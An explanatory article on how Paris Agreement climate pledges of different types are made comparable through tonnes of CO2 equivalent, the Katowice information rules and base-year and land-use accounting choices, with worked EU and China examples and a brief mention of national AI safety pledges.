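# How the Paris rules make unlike climate pledges comparable, and what would carry over to national AI safety pledges

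## Why national climate pledges come in different units

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, most of the world's governments try to hold global warming well below 2 °C, and if possible to 1.5 °C, above its pre-industrial level. The treaty sets no emissions limit for any country. Each Party (a state that has joined, or the European Union) writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and chooses both its form and its size. One government may pledge a number of tonnes, while another pledges to expand its forests. Much of the work under the Agreement since then has gone into making such pledges comparable, and most of that work relies on a common unit, the tonne of CO2 equivalent. National AI safety pledges would raise the same difficulty, but they have no such common unit.

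### From negotiated targets to self-written ones

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which preceded the Paris Agreement, diplomats by contrast negotiated a target for each industrialised country and wrote it into an annex of the treaty: 8 per cent below 1990 emissions for the European Community, 7 per cent below for the United States and 6 per cent below for Japan, while Australia obtained a rise of 8 per cent. The targets were all in the same unit, because they covered the same six gases and the same years, 2008 to 2012. Each country's budget for those five years was its base-year emissions multiplied by the permitted percentage and then by five. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a cut of 8 per cent could therefore emit 460 million tonnes over the period. If it emitted more, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next budget for every tonne of excess.

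This system covered little of the world. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia took no target for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to negotiate a successor that would bind everyone, and instead listed what each was willing to do by 2020. They followed that model in 2013, when they invited all countries to prepare their own contributions ahead of the Paris conference, and the Agreement then built on what countries submitted. The negotiators gave up uniformity to get participation and largely got it, though not every country has stayed. The United States has now left the Paris Agreement for a second time, as The Straits Times reported in *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth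 of what’s needed* (2026).

Under Article 4 of the Agreement, each Party writes its own pledge, and its duties are mostly procedural. Every Party must prepare an NDC, communicate it and keep one in force. UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024), the yearly synthesis of all pledges by the UN climate convention's secretariat, restates the wording that the NDC is one the Party "intends to achieve". On the usual reading, a Party breaks the treaty by filing no pledge, but not merely by missing one it has filed. The International Court of Justice took a somewhat stricter view in its advisory opinion of July 2025, which held that Parties must make a serious effort to meet their pledges. Every five years, a Party must submit a new NDC that goes further than the last and reflects its highest possible ambition. It may also raise an existing pledge at any time.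 With each pledge, it must supply the information others need to understand it, and the Parties agreed a list of that information at Katowice in 2018.

Finally, the treaty requires each Party to account for its NDC. In doing so, the Party must promote "comparability", accuracy, completeness and a few other principles, and avoid counting the same reduction twice.

Many Parties are late in meeting even their procedural duties. The Parties had agreed to submit NDCs nine to twelve months before the yearly conference at which they are due, which for the current round meant February 2025 at the latest. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) counted new pledges from only 64 Parties by the end of that September. The number had reached 163 by 9 November 2026, according to a draft decision from that month's climate conference, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026).

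### The kinds of pledge

Governments choose the form of their own pledges, and they use five main forms. The shares in the table come from UNFCCC (2024), the latest edition of the synthesis report to cover all Parties (195 at the time). The 2025 and 2026 editions cover only the Parties that had filed new pledges. Liberia's figure comes from UNDP, the UN's development agency.

| Type | What the Party promises | Example | Share of Parties |
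|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute target | A stated emissions level, or a cut from the emissions of a past year | European Union: at least 55% below 1990 by 2030 | 37% |
| Intensity target | A cut in emissions per unit of economic output (GDP) | India, pledge of 2022: 45% below 2005 by 2030 | 46%, counted together with baseline targets |
| Baseline target | Emissions a stated percentage below a forecast without new policy ("business as usual") | Liberia: 64% below the forecast by 2035 | 46%, counted together with intensity targets |
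| Policy-only pledge | Policies or actions, with no emissions figure | Egypt, pledge of 2015: energy efficiency and renewable power | 6% |
| Non-greenhouse-gas target | A number in some other unit | India, pledge of 2022: about half of power capacity from non-fossil sources by 2030 | No separate figure |

These shares overlap because one NDC can hold several kinds of promise, as India's did. Liberia's has a baseline target but also promises a deforestation rate 10 per cent lower and 200,000 more hectares of protected land. The same synthesis reports that 51 per cent of Parties included strategies, plans and actions for low-emission development, although only 6 per cent made policy-only pledges. These two figures are consistent if most of the 51 per cent also gave a numerical target, as 94 per cent of all Parties did. About a dozen governments gave no numerical target that could be converted.

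Each government also counts equally in these shares, whatever its size. The European Union and its 27 members file one joint pledge, which UNFCCC counts as 28 Parties. About 72 Parties, or 37 per cent, have absolute targets, and the EU pledge covers well over a third of them. Without the EU and its members, the share would be about 26 per cent.

The closest figure for non-greenhouse-gas targets comes from UNFCCC's 2025 synthesis. It reports that 75 per cent of the 64 Parties gave a quantitative target related to one of the global efforts or mitigation options in recent decisions, such as tripling renewable energy capacity. This category does not exactly match non-greenhouse-gas targets, but many of the targets in it are presumably in units such as megawatts or hectares.

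Two pledges of the same type can still differ in what they count. All NDCs cover CO2, but in the 2024 synthesis 91 per cent of Parties covered methane, 54 per cent covered hydrofluorocarbons (the gases in refrigerators and air conditioners) and 26 per cent covered nitrogen trifluoride, which chipmakers use. About a fifth of Parties had no economy-wide target and made pledges for only some sectors. A pledge to cut emissions to 30 per cent below 2010 levels can therefore apply to a larger or smaller share of a country's emissions, depending on which gases and sectors its government left out.

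### The tonne of CO2 equivalent

Greenhouse gases differ in strength and in how long they last. Methane traps far more heat than CO2 while it is in the air, but it breaks down after a decade or so, whereas part of any CO2 release stays for many centuries. To put the gases on one scale, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on the subject, calculates a global warming potential (GWP) for each. This is the heat that a pulse of one tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that one tonne of CO2 traps over the same period. A country's total is then a weighted sum:

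emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent = Σ (tonnes of each gas × GWP of that gas)

The CMA, the meeting of the Parties to the Paris Agreement, sets the reporting rules. In 2018 it required countries to use the 100-year global warming potentials from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) until it agrees on a later set. Methane's value is 28, so countries report one tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

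The choice of time period and IPCC edition changes the numbers considerably. Over 20 years instead of 100, the same IPCC report gives methane a value of 84. Kyoto's first commitment period used an older 100-year value, 21. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 and 4 million tonnes of methane a year would have reported 184 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent under Kyoto, but reports 212 million under the Paris rules for the same emissions. A cut "from 1990" is therefore meaningful only if the government uses the same set of values for 1990 and the target year. The UNFCCC secretariat faces this problem in every synthesis report. For the 2024 report, it used values from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, which are newer than those the rules prescribe for national reports, and converted the pledges that relied on other values.

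So the tonne of CO2 equivalent is partly a convention. It is still an unusually good unit, for four reasons.

Emissions can be added across countries. The UN Environment Programme puts the world's 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, as Hindustan Times reported in *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026). A tonne from a Polish power station counts the same in that total as a tonne from a Brazilian cattle ranch.

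Tonnes can also be exchanged one for one. CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so where it is emitted makes no difference to the warming. A government that finds cuts expensive at home can pay for them abroad and count them towards its own pledge, provided the seller does not count them too. In the 2024 synthesis, 78 per cent of Parties said they would or might use some form of the Agreement's voluntary cooperation, which includes such trades. Exchanges between gases are less exact. The figure of 28 for methane is an average over a century, so replacing a methane cut with a CO2 cut counted as equal gives up earlier cooling for a more lasting effect.

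Third, governments estimate their emissions in tonnes by agreed methods. They usually multiply a quantity they already record, such as fuel sold, by a standard factor, and seldom measure emissions at the chimney. A litre of diesel, for example, emits about 2.7 kilograms of CO2 wherever it is burned. The IPCC's 2006 guidelines set out these methods for each sector, so two statisticians with the same fuel data should get nearly the same answer.

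Forests are a weak point in emissions accounting. The UNFCCC puts world emissions in 2019 at 52.9 billion tonnes without land use and around 56.7 billion with it, and notes that the countries' own inventories would add up to less than the second figure. The main reason is that definitions of human-caused uptake differ. Forests absorb more carbon as CO2 levels rise, and national inventories tend to count that extra uptake on managed land as human-caused, while global models count it as natural. The uncertainty in the totals also makes small changes hard to confirm. The 2025 world total was 0.16 billion tonnes (0.3 per cent) lower than that of 2024, and the UN Environment Programme does not take this as a sign that emissions have peaked.

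Lastly, tonnes of emissions are tied to the harm they cause, and this property is probably the hardest to find in any other field. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, by about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes on the IPCC's best estimate of 2021. Scientists can therefore state a carbon budget, which was 500 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards for an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. In 2024 the UNFCCC calculated that the pledges of the time would use up 86 per cent of that budget by 2030. Fewer tonnes of any greenhouse gas mean less warming, but methane does not accumulate in the way CO2 does, so its tonnes are a looser guide to temperature even after conversion to CO2 equivalent. Temperature is itself only an indirect measure of harms such as floods and failed harvests.

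### Three senses of "comparable"

The accounting duty in Article 4 requires comparability but doesn't specify what Parties should compare with what. In practice, "comparability" has three senses, which place very different requirements on a pledge's unit.

A Party's progress can be measured against its own pledge if the starting value, current value and target are all in the same unit, which can be any unit the Party chooses, such as hectares. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) assessed the progress of 79 Parties in this way, although their targets were of many types. Parties use biennial transparency reports to report their emissions and their progress towards their pledges. A year later, the secretariat found that 61 Parties, with about 66 per cent of global emissions, had made progress against their own targets between 2020 and 2022, according to the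 Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The count shows that each of these Parties moved towards its target, but not how much they achieved together, because a country that made a little progress towards an easy target counts the same as one that made a lot of progress towards a hard one.

Pledges can't be compared by their percentages alone. Liberia pledges a 64 per cent cut, the European Union 55 and India 45, but Liberia measures from a forecast, the EU measures from its actual emissions in 1990, and India's target is for emissions per unit of GDP, so its total emissions may keep rising if its economy grows fast enough. The IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* reports that most emerging and developing economies have pledged "reductions" against a baseline of faster growth, and that the developing economies' pledges imply a rise in energy emissions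 of 2.6 per cent a year to 2035. Converting every pledge into tonnes removes this confusion, but it doesn't show which country is trying harder, because the same cut in tonnes can burden a poor country much more than a rich one. Judging effort also requires a view of what is fair.

The third comparison is between the combined pledges and the global goal. It has to be made in tonnes, because the pledges must be added up and the goal must be in the same unit as the sum. In the 2026 synthesis, the pledges cut emissions to 6 per cent below 2019 levels by 2035, or 9 per cent if poorer countries also deliver what they have made conditional on outside support, as Business Standard reported in *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5 °C would take a cut of about 60 per cent. The sum depends on which countries are counted. A year earlier the UN's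 estimate was 10 per cent, and The Straits Times notes that the UN was then still modelling many missing pledges and had not yet taken out the United States.

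## Writing a pledge that others can read: the Katowice information rules

Nobody can check a climate pledge that consists only of a percentage and a year. As Bodansky (2017) explains in *Elaborating the Paris Agreement*, a government must also state the period, sectors, gases and assumptions behind its pledge. Otherwise others can't tell what it has promised or, later, whether it has delivered. Article 4 of the Agreement therefore requires each Party to supply the information "necessary for clarity, transparency and understanding" with its NDC. Decision 4/CMA.1, adopted at Katowice in December 2018 (UNFCCC, *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21*), lists that information in Annex I and sets out in Annex II how a Party must count its emissions after filing its pledge.

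### The seven headings

Annex I works like a form with 30 lettered items under seven headings. Brazil's pledge of November 2024 shows what the answers look like.

| Heading | Question for the reader | Brazil's answer, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | What is the target, and what does the Party measure it from? | 59 to 67% below 2005 emissions, or 850 million to 1.05 billion tonnes |
| Time frame | When does the target apply? | In 2035 |
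| Scope and coverage | Which emissions count? | Those of the whole economy, minus the CO2 that land absorbs |
| Planning processes | Who prepared the pledge, and how? | Federal ministries, through a joint climate committee |
| Assumptions and methods | How does the Party calculate its figures? | IPCC inventory methods and 100-year warming potentials |
| Fairness and ambition | Why is this a fair share? | It goes beyond the 2030 pledge and covers the whole economy, although Brazil is a developing country |
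| Contribution to the global goal | How does the pledge help to limit warming? | It is a step towards net zero emissions by 2050 |

Most of what a reader needs to convert a pledge into tonnes is in the information on the reference point. The Party gives its base year or other starting point, the value of its indicator in that year, the target as a number and the sources of its data. It also says when it may revise the reference values. Brazil's percentages and tonnages together imply that it emitted about 2.56 billion tonnes in 2005 (1.05 billion divided by 0.41).

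That base-year value can matter more than the percentage. In 2020 Brazil kept its 2030 target at 43 per cent below 2005 emissions but switched to a newer inventory, which put 2005 emissions at 2.8 billion tonnes instead of 2.1 billion. The target then allowed 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. This makes the item on revisions one of the most useful on the form for percentage pledges, though it is easy to overlook. A government can largely avoid the problem by also stating its target in tonnes, as Brazil now does.

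China's headline target for 2035 is a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from "peak levels", with no year or tonnage given for the peak. If one analyst expects a peak of 14 billion tonnes and another expects 15 billion, they will read a 10 per cent cut as a target of 12.6 and 13.5 billion tonnes respectively. That gap is about twice the gap between a 7 per cent cut and a 10 per cent cut from either peak.

The Party states its time frame by giving start and end dates and saying whether the target covers one year or several. Brazil's target is for 2035 alone, so it does not limit the country's emissions in earlier years.

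Under "scope and coverage", the Party lists the sectors, gases and "pools" (stores of carbon such as soil or dead wood) that its pledge covers. It must also explain how it has tried to include every category of emissions. For Brazil, the treatment of forests matters most, because clearing land has long been the country's largest source of emissions.

Three items under assumptions and methods also concern forests, and cover choices that can change a national total without changing the amount of carbon in the atmosphere. A Party may treat wildfires and other natural disturbances on managed land separately, together with the regrowth that follows. It may count the carbon in felled timber as emitted at once, or as stored for decades in buildings and furniture. It may also adjust for the age of its forests, which absorb less carbon as they mature. Each Party makes these choices itself but has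 to disclose them under the annex.

The same heading covers the models, data and assumptions behind any baseline. For a baseline target, this is the most important information a country provides, because the country measures its cut from that forecast. Parties also state here whether they intend to use the Agreement's voluntary cooperation. If they do, their own emissions may stay above the target.

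The answers on planning, fairness and the global goal help readers judge whether a pledge has support at home or is demanding enough for the country, though they don't change the number of tonnes. Parties describe their institutions and public consultation, and how the latest global stocktake (the five-yearly review of collective progress) informed the pledge. They also explain why they consider the pledge fair and how it goes beyond the previous one. Rajamani and Bodansky (2019), in *The Paris Rulebook*, compare this duty to explain with a judge's duty to give reasons for a ruling, which lets others challenge the reasoning.

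A Party can complete the whole form without giving readers enough information to calculate its emissions in tonnes. India's indicator is emissions per unit of GDP, so it satisfies the items on the reference point by giving that ratio for 2005 and for the target year. No item expressly requires it to state the level of emissions it expects. A Party whose pledge consists only of policies has even more discretion. If it has no indicator to report, it provides "other relevant information" and decides for itself what is relevant.

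### From "may include" to "shall provide"

Governments first agreed on the seven headings in Lima in December 2014, as guidance for the pledges they were about to write, and repeated them a year later in the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement. *Technical Details*, a guide to the rules by the World Resources Institute (WRI), sets the old and new wording side by side. In the Lima and Paris versions, each heading is a single phrase, and what Parties provide "may include, as appropriate" the information they name. At Katowice, the Parties added the items under each heading and changed the wording so that they "shall provide" the information in Annex I "as applicable" to their NDCs.

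The new verb has legal force. CMA decisions are not ordinarily binding, as Bodansky explains, but Article 4.8 obliges Parties to supply their information "in accordance with" such decisions. The CMA can therefore make binding rules on this subject, as long as it words them as duties. Governments had chosen not to use that power in 2015.

Two years later, the Parties were far from agreed on using it. UNFCCC's *Preliminary material in preparation for the first iteration of the informal note* (2017) lists the views Parties had put forward by the Bonn conference that November, without naming the countries. Some wanted guidance that would help the secretariat add up pledges and overcome the difficulties it had met in its first attempt. Others wanted guidance that would "not aim to enable the quantification of NDCs" and would impose no common type or format. Proposed starting dates ranged from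 the updates due in 2020 to pledges for periods from 2031 onwards.

Parties also disagreed about whether rich and poor countries should follow the same list and whether it should cover finance and adaptation to climate change as well as emissions. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that includes China and India, wanted separate rules and the wider scope.

These disputes were still open at the end of the first week of the Katowice talks. The key sentence in the UNFCCC draft of 7 December 2018 has "shall provide" and "may include" as bracketed alternatives. The pair appears once for developed countries and once for developing countries, with the words "over time" added for developing countries. Six more bracketed blocks cover adaptation, finance, technology and other kinds of support. One would have required developed countries to state in their NDCs how much finance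 they would provide over the next two and five years. The UNFCCC draft of 8 December 2018 keeps the brackets and adds the item for policy-only pledges that have no indicator.

A week later the Parties adopted a single rule for everyone, which used "shall" and omitted the six blocks. Those who had wanted separate or wider rules seem to have settled for other provisions in the decision, which include a promise to support developing countries in preparing their pledges and a statement that NDCs may have parts that do not concern emissions.

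The late start probably also made the duty easier to accept. The duty applies only to second and later NDCs, although the CMA "strongly encourages" Parties to supply the same information with their first. Most first NDCs ran to 2030, and the revised versions governments filed around 2020 still counted as first NDCs. So for most countries, the duty first applied to the pledges for 2035, which were due in February 2025, more than six years after Katowice.

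Each Party mostly decides for itself what "as applicable" means in practice. The phrase has a legitimate use, because a government that has left forests out of its pledge doesn't need to report the age of its trees. A few weeks before Katowice, the American climate policy centre C2ES recommended very similar wording in *Essential Elements of the Paris 'Rulebook'* (2018), which draws on informal talks among senior negotiators. C2ES thought the wording would balance international guidance against national discretion.

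But a Party can also use the phrase to avoid an awkward question. According to WRI, each Party will decide whether elements of the guidance apply to its NDC. The expert teams that examine countries' later progress reports may consult the information, but C2ES notes that they do not review it in its own right. The Agreement's compliance committee takes up cases where a Party has failed to file or maintain an NDC, but an incomplete NDC can meet that requirement. A government that skips an item it should answer therefore risks little more than criticism.

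### Annex II: counting emissions against the pledge

Annex II turns four principles from the Paris decision into accounting rules:

- Parties count emissions and removals with methods and common metrics that the IPCC has assessed and the CMA has adopted.
- They keep to the same definitions, data sources and methods from the filing of a pledge to the final report on it, with limits on technical changes to baselines.
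- They strive to include every category of emissions and removals, and go on counting any category they have once included.
- They explain why they have left a category out.

The two annexes overlap, because a pledge depends on its accounting rules as much as on its headline target. Bodansky gives the example of global warming potentials. Governments could have let each Party name its own values in its up-front information, but they prescribed one set for all, so a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide everywhere. For pledges in tonnes, Annex II thus comes close to a common method.

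The Katowice rules do much less for pledges in other units. A Party whose NDC falls outside the IPCC's methods only has to provide information on the methodology it used instead. The UNFCCC draft of 7 December would also have required such a Party to estimate the emissions and removals that its target involved. A government that promised to plant a certain number of hectares, for example, would have published its own figure in tonnes alongside the pledge. The adopted decision does not include this requirement, so outside analysts have to make the estimate themselves.

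The wording on coverage is also soft, since a Party need only "strive" to include everything. Even so, according to the UNFCCC, 89 per cent of the 64 Parties in the 2025 synthesis have economy-wide targets, up from 81 per cent in the same Parties' previous pledges. This increase can't be attributed to Annex II alone, because in 2023 the CMA separately encouraged Parties to cover all gases and sectors in their next NDCs.

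### How fully Parties supply the information

The secretariat used the Katowice guidance to read the new pledges. According to the UNFCCC, 91 per cent of the 64 Parties provided the necessary information, so about six did not. That is a high rate for the first round in which most countries had to provide it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the share of Parties that provided the information. The 64 Parties produced only about 30 per cent of world emissions in 2019. They had all filed by September 2025, and governments that file early may well be more careful than those that file late. The share also does not measure the quality of their answers. A government that describes its baseline model in detail and one that describes it in a sentence can both count as having provided the information. And because each Party decides which items apply to it, Parties do not all answer the same items.

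On the global stocktake item, 88 per cent of Parties in the same synthesis said that the stocktake had informed their pledges, but only 80 per cent gave information to support this. About five of the 64 Parties therefore made the claim without supporting it.

A 2018 study by Harald Winkler and colleagues, which Rajamani and Bodansky summarise, found a much larger gap in the fairness claims made in the first round of NDCs. Most claims either had no evidence behind them or relied on analysis by the country's own experts. Few Parties cited independent evidence, and none of those considered what would follow if every country reasoned the same way. Many countries argued, for instance, that their pledge was fair because they produced only a small share of the world's emissions, but together these countries produced 24 per cent of the total.

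Winkler's team studied pledges that governments wrote before the Katowice rules existed, but the rules probably haven't fixed this weakness. Parties already had the fairness question in 2015, because it was on the Lima list. The new items direct them to discuss equity and the relevant articles of the treaty, but don't require independent evidence or a test of what the same argument would mean for other countries. By contrast, someone who doubts a base-year figure can compare it with the country's emissions inventory.

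### Disclosure or a common form

At Katowice, governments accepted a duty to explain their pledges, but not to write them in the same way. A critic can fairly object that explanation is a poor substitute for comparability. Even if India and Brazil each give thirty honest answers about their pledges, the pledges are still different kinds of promise, and somebody else has to convert them. Doelle (2019) is less critical in *The Heart of the Paris Rulebook*, finding that the basics appear to be in place but that gaps and uncertainties may cause problems when countries carry out the rules.

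The usual reply is that stricter rules would have driven countries away, and the negotiators had reason to worry about this. The United States had announced in August 2017 that it intended to leave the Agreement. On 9 December 2018, during the Katowice conference, Climate Home News reported that Brazil's incoming environment minister planned to review the country's membership. A year earlier, Bodansky had described a trade-off between precision and legal force, in which governments could write detailed rules as advice or general rules as binding duties. The Katowice list is both detailed and binding, and the words "as applicable" seem to have made that combination acceptable.

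This reply is convincing as an argument against requiring every country to make the same type of pledge. Governments had joined the Agreement on the understanding that they would choose the form of their own pledges, and requiring them all to pledge in tonnes would have reopened that bargain.

It is less convincing as a reason to oppose fuller disclosure. The UNFCCC list of 2017 includes several proposals that would still have let each country choose its own pledge. Parties with intensity targets would have given the emissions they expected in the target year. Those with policies that do not show up in national inventories would have estimated the savings in units that others could add up. All Parties would have put their information in a table attached to the NDC.

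These proposals also had drawbacks. If a government publishes an expected level of emissions, others may treat it as a limit, which a country with an intensity target wants to avoid. A small government may also lack the staff to model the effect of each policy. It is impossible to know whether any country would have left the agreement because of such a requirement, but it seems unlikely that many would have if the rules had let them label the figure as an estimate and give a range.

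Governments will soon be able to revisit the information rules. The drafts of December 2018 scheduled a review for 2023 and a decision in 2024, but the Parties moved both back by four years in the UNFCCC decision. The CMA is now due to begin reviewing both annexes in 2027 and to consider a decision in 2028. The pledges for 2035 were therefore submitted under the original list. Any change would come in time for the next round, which is due around the start of 2030.

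## Converting absolute targets into tonnes

Absolute targets are the easiest pledges to convert, because each takes a single multiplication:

target level = base-year emissions × (1 − percentage cut)

A country that emitted 200 million tonnes in its base year and pledges a 40 per cent cut is promising to emit no more than 120 million. If the pledge also states a level in tonnes, as Brazil's does, no conversion is needed. Most of the difficulty in converting comes from the base-year figure, which depends on several choices even though it describes past emissions.

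The European Union pledges to cut its net emissions by 66.25 to 72.5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2035, a range the pledge calls "indicative". The Council of the European Union's *EU submission of an updated Nationally Determined Contribution* (2025) explains that both figures come from straight lines between other EU targets. The line from 55 per cent in 2030 to net zero in 2050 gives 66.25 per cent in 2035, and the line from 55 per cent in 2030 to 90 per cent in 2040 gives 72.5 per cent. The 2040 target was still under negotiation when the EU filed its pledge, and the Council and the European Parliament agreed on it only on 9 December 2025, according to cep's *EU Climate Targets*.

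It gives no tonnage for 1990 and refers readers to the EU's emissions inventory instead. The edition current at the time, by Mandl, Pinterits and colleagues (2025), in *Annual European Union greenhouse gas inventory 1990–2023 and inventory document 2025*, puts net emissions in 1990 at 4,635 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The two ends of the range are then:

- 4,635 × (1 − 0.6625) = 1,564 million tonnes
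- 4,635 × (1 − 0.725) = 1,275 million tonnes

Expressing the pledge in tonnes makes it easy to compare with the EU's past cuts. Net emissions were 2,786 million tonnes in 2024, according to the European Environment Agency's *Key trends and drivers in GHG emissions in the EU*. They have fallen by an average of about 54 million tonnes a year since 1990. To meet the pledge, they would have to fall by 111 to 137 million tonnes a year until 2035.

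### The base year

The same level of emissions can look like a large or a moderate cut, depending on the base year. The percentages below all describe the EU's 2035 range, using base-year figures from Mandl and colleagues' 2025 inventory.

| Base year | Net emissions in that year (million tonnes) | Cut needed to reach 1,564 | Cut needed to reach 1,275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,635 | 66% | 73% |
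| 2005 | 4,199 | 63% | 70% |
| 2023 | 2,908 | 46% | 56% |

For the same reason, two countries that pledge the same percentage from different years may be promising very different things. Suppose Romania pledged to halve its emissions from 1990 levels and Spain pledged to halve its emissions from 2023 levels. (In reality, both are covered by the EU's joint pledge and have no separate ones.) Romania emitted 230 million tonnes in 1990 and 57 million in 2023, while Spain emitted 251 million and 219 million. Romania's limit would therefore be 115 million tonnes and Spain's 109 million. Romania could double its current emissions and still keep its pledge, while Spain would have to halve its own.

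A shared base year would narrow this difference but not remove it. If Spain also measured from 1990, its limit would be 125 million tonnes, still 43 per cent below its 2023 emissions.

Early base years are still defensible. Under a 2023 base, a country that closed its coal plants in the 1990s gets no credit for doing so, while one that waited starts from a higher level. But an early base year also credits cuts that had little to do with climate policy, such as those that followed the collapse of communist-era heavy industry in Romania. Converting both pledges into tonnes and comparing them with current emissions at least shows how much each country still has to cut.

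### Gross or net of the land-use sector

Unlike net emissions, gross emissions leave out the land-use sector. In the EU, forests and other managed land absorb more CO2 than they release, so the net figure is lower. The sector absorbed 237 million tonnes in 1990, so gross emissions that year were 4,872 million tonnes.

The EU uses net emissions for both 1990 and 2035, but it could have used gross emissions for both, or followed New Zealand, which compares net emissions in the target year with gross emissions in the base year. How much each method allows the EU to emit from power stations, cars, farms and other sources outside the land-use sector depends on how much its land absorbs in 2035. The European Environment Agency's *Total net greenhouse gas emission trends and projections in Europe* gives two values that can stand in for that amount, the 198 million tonnes that EU land absorbed in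 2023 and the 310 million that the EU aims for in 2030.

| How to read "66.25 per cent below 1990" | Gross emissions allowed in 2035 if land absorbs 198 million tonnes | Gross emissions allowed if land absorbs 310 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Gross in both years | 1,644 | 1,644 |
| Net in both years (the EU's method) | 1,762 | 1,874 |
| Gross in 1990, net in 2035 (New Zealand's method) | 1,842 | 1,954 |

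With the larger sink, the choice of method changes the result by up to 310 million tonnes, about what Poland emitted in 2023. The EU's method would be stricter than a gross target only if EU land absorbed less than 80 million tonnes in 2035.

A net target also makes a government responsible for what happens to its forests. The EU's land absorbed 347 million tonnes in 2005 but now absorbs less, because forests have aged, harvesting has increased and the climate has changed. The EU has to make up for each lost tonne with cuts elsewhere. Supporters of net targets can reasonably say that this gives governments a reason to look after their forests, and that warming depends on the net figure anyway. Climate Action Tracker, a group of analysts who rate national pledges, prefers gross targets. In *2035 NDC* (2025), its assessment of China's pledge, it argues that stating gross emissions year by year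 would make targets "immune to creative accounting". Gross targets also avoid the uncertainty of forest accounting.

The best compromise is probably to state the land-use part separately, so that readers can calculate the target with and without it. The EU hasn't fully done this for 2035. It has entered a placeholder in the parts of the Katowice form that cover how it will treat wildfires, harvested timber and ageing forests, pending its post-2030 policies.

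Even officials can confuse the two totals. The Council of the European Union writes in the pledge that emissions "excluding" the land-use sector fell to 3,133 million tonnes in 2022. *Annual European Union greenhouse gas inventory 1990–2022 and inventory document 2024* (Mandl, Pinterits and colleagues, 2024) lists 3,133 million tonnes as that year's total with land use and 3,369 million as the total without it. An analyst who relied on the pledge would therefore understate emissions without land use by 236 million tonnes.

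### Gases and sectors

The EU's target covers all seven greenhouse gases that countries report. If it covered only CO2, it would not have limited about 640 million tonnes of the EU's 2023 emissions, or 22 per cent of the net total. Most of that is methane from livestock, waste and fuel production, and nitrous oxide from farm soils. When a target covers only some gases, an analyst therefore has to convert it using base-year emissions of those gases alone, and estimate the rest separately.

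International transport causes a smaller mismatch. National inventories leave out international flights and shipping, but the EU includes part of both in its pledge. For 2035 it counts CO2 from flights on which airlines pay the EU's carbon price, and half the emissions from ship voyages that start or end outside the EU. It may widen its coverage of flights when it revises its carbon market law.

The EU's 2030 pledge also includes some international transport. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)552* (2024), a summary of the EU's first biennial transparency report, reports that 2022 emissions were 32.6 per cent below 1990 levels on the inventory's coverage and 31.8 per cent below on the pledge's. The range of 1,275 to 1,564 million tonnes uses the inventory's coverage, so the official limit should be a little higher.

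Anyone tracking the target also has to take the base-year and current-year figures from the same set of statistics. For example, *EU greenhouse gas emissions rose in 2025, data shows* (Weise, 2026) cites an early estimate of 3.31 billion tonnes for 2024 from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. That is over 500 million tonnes more than the net inventory total for the same year, so comparing it with the net figure for 1990 would make the EU's progress look much worse than it is.

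### When the past changes

Statisticians revise old emissions figures as their methods improve, and they normally recalculate the figures for every year back to 1990 so that the series stays consistent. These revisions affect percentage targets and tonnage targets differently. If a country emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, emits 80 million now and has pledged a 50 per cent cut from the base year, it must cut its current emissions by 37.5 per cent, to 50 million. If its statisticians then find a missed source that adds 10 per cent to every year's figure, current emissions become 88 million tonnes and the target becomes 55 million, so the remaining cut is still 37.5 per cent. If the country had instead pledged to reduce its emissions to 50 million tonnes, it would now need a cut of 43 per cent.

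Revisions to an inventory rarely change every year's figure by the same proportion. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the EU inventory, the estimate of net emissions for 1990 fell from 4,649 to 4,635 million tonnes, which lowered the EU's 2035 target range by only 4 to 5 million tonnes. But the estimate for 2022 rose from 3,133 to 3,193 million tonnes, mainly because the estimate of what land absorbed that year was revised down by 53 million tonnes. The EU's reported cut between 1990 and 2022 therefore shrank from 32.6 to 31.1 per cent, although its actual emissions had not changed.

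Revisions have the greatest effect on countries whose forests absorb nearly as much as the rest of the country emits. In the 2024 edition, Mandl and colleagues reported that Sweden emitted a net 19.9 million tonnes in 1990 and absorbed a net 3.4 million in 2022, a cut of 117 per cent. In the 2025 edition, they put the 1990 figure at 11.9 million, and their figures imply net emissions of about 10.6 million in 2022, a cut of only about 11 per cent.

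Under the Kyoto Protocol, experts reviewed each country's base-year figure at the start, and its budget in tonnes then stayed fixed for the whole period. This prevented a government from getting a looser target when its base-year figure was revised, as Brazil did in 2020, but it also kept known errors in the budget. The EU says it may update its base-year value when inventory methods improve, as the Paris rules allow, so the tonnage of its 2035 target will probably change again.

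### China's peak

China's 2035 pledge is to cut net emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak, across the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) describes it as China's first absolute target, after earlier pledges that relied on emissions per unit of GDP. The formula is the same as for the EU, but the base-year figure is missing because the peak is not stated. Eco-Business' *China commits to emissions-cutting targets for first time* noted that China had not formally declared a peak in its total greenhouse gas emissions when President Xi Jinping announced the target in September 2025.

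Independent analysts therefore have to assume a peak. The Center for Global Sustainability (CGS) at the University of Maryland uses a range, from a peak in 2024 to one about 2 per cent higher in 2025 or 2026. CGS puts 2025 emissions at 14.2 billion tonnes, including land use. If that figure is taken as the peak for illustration, the target changes as follows.

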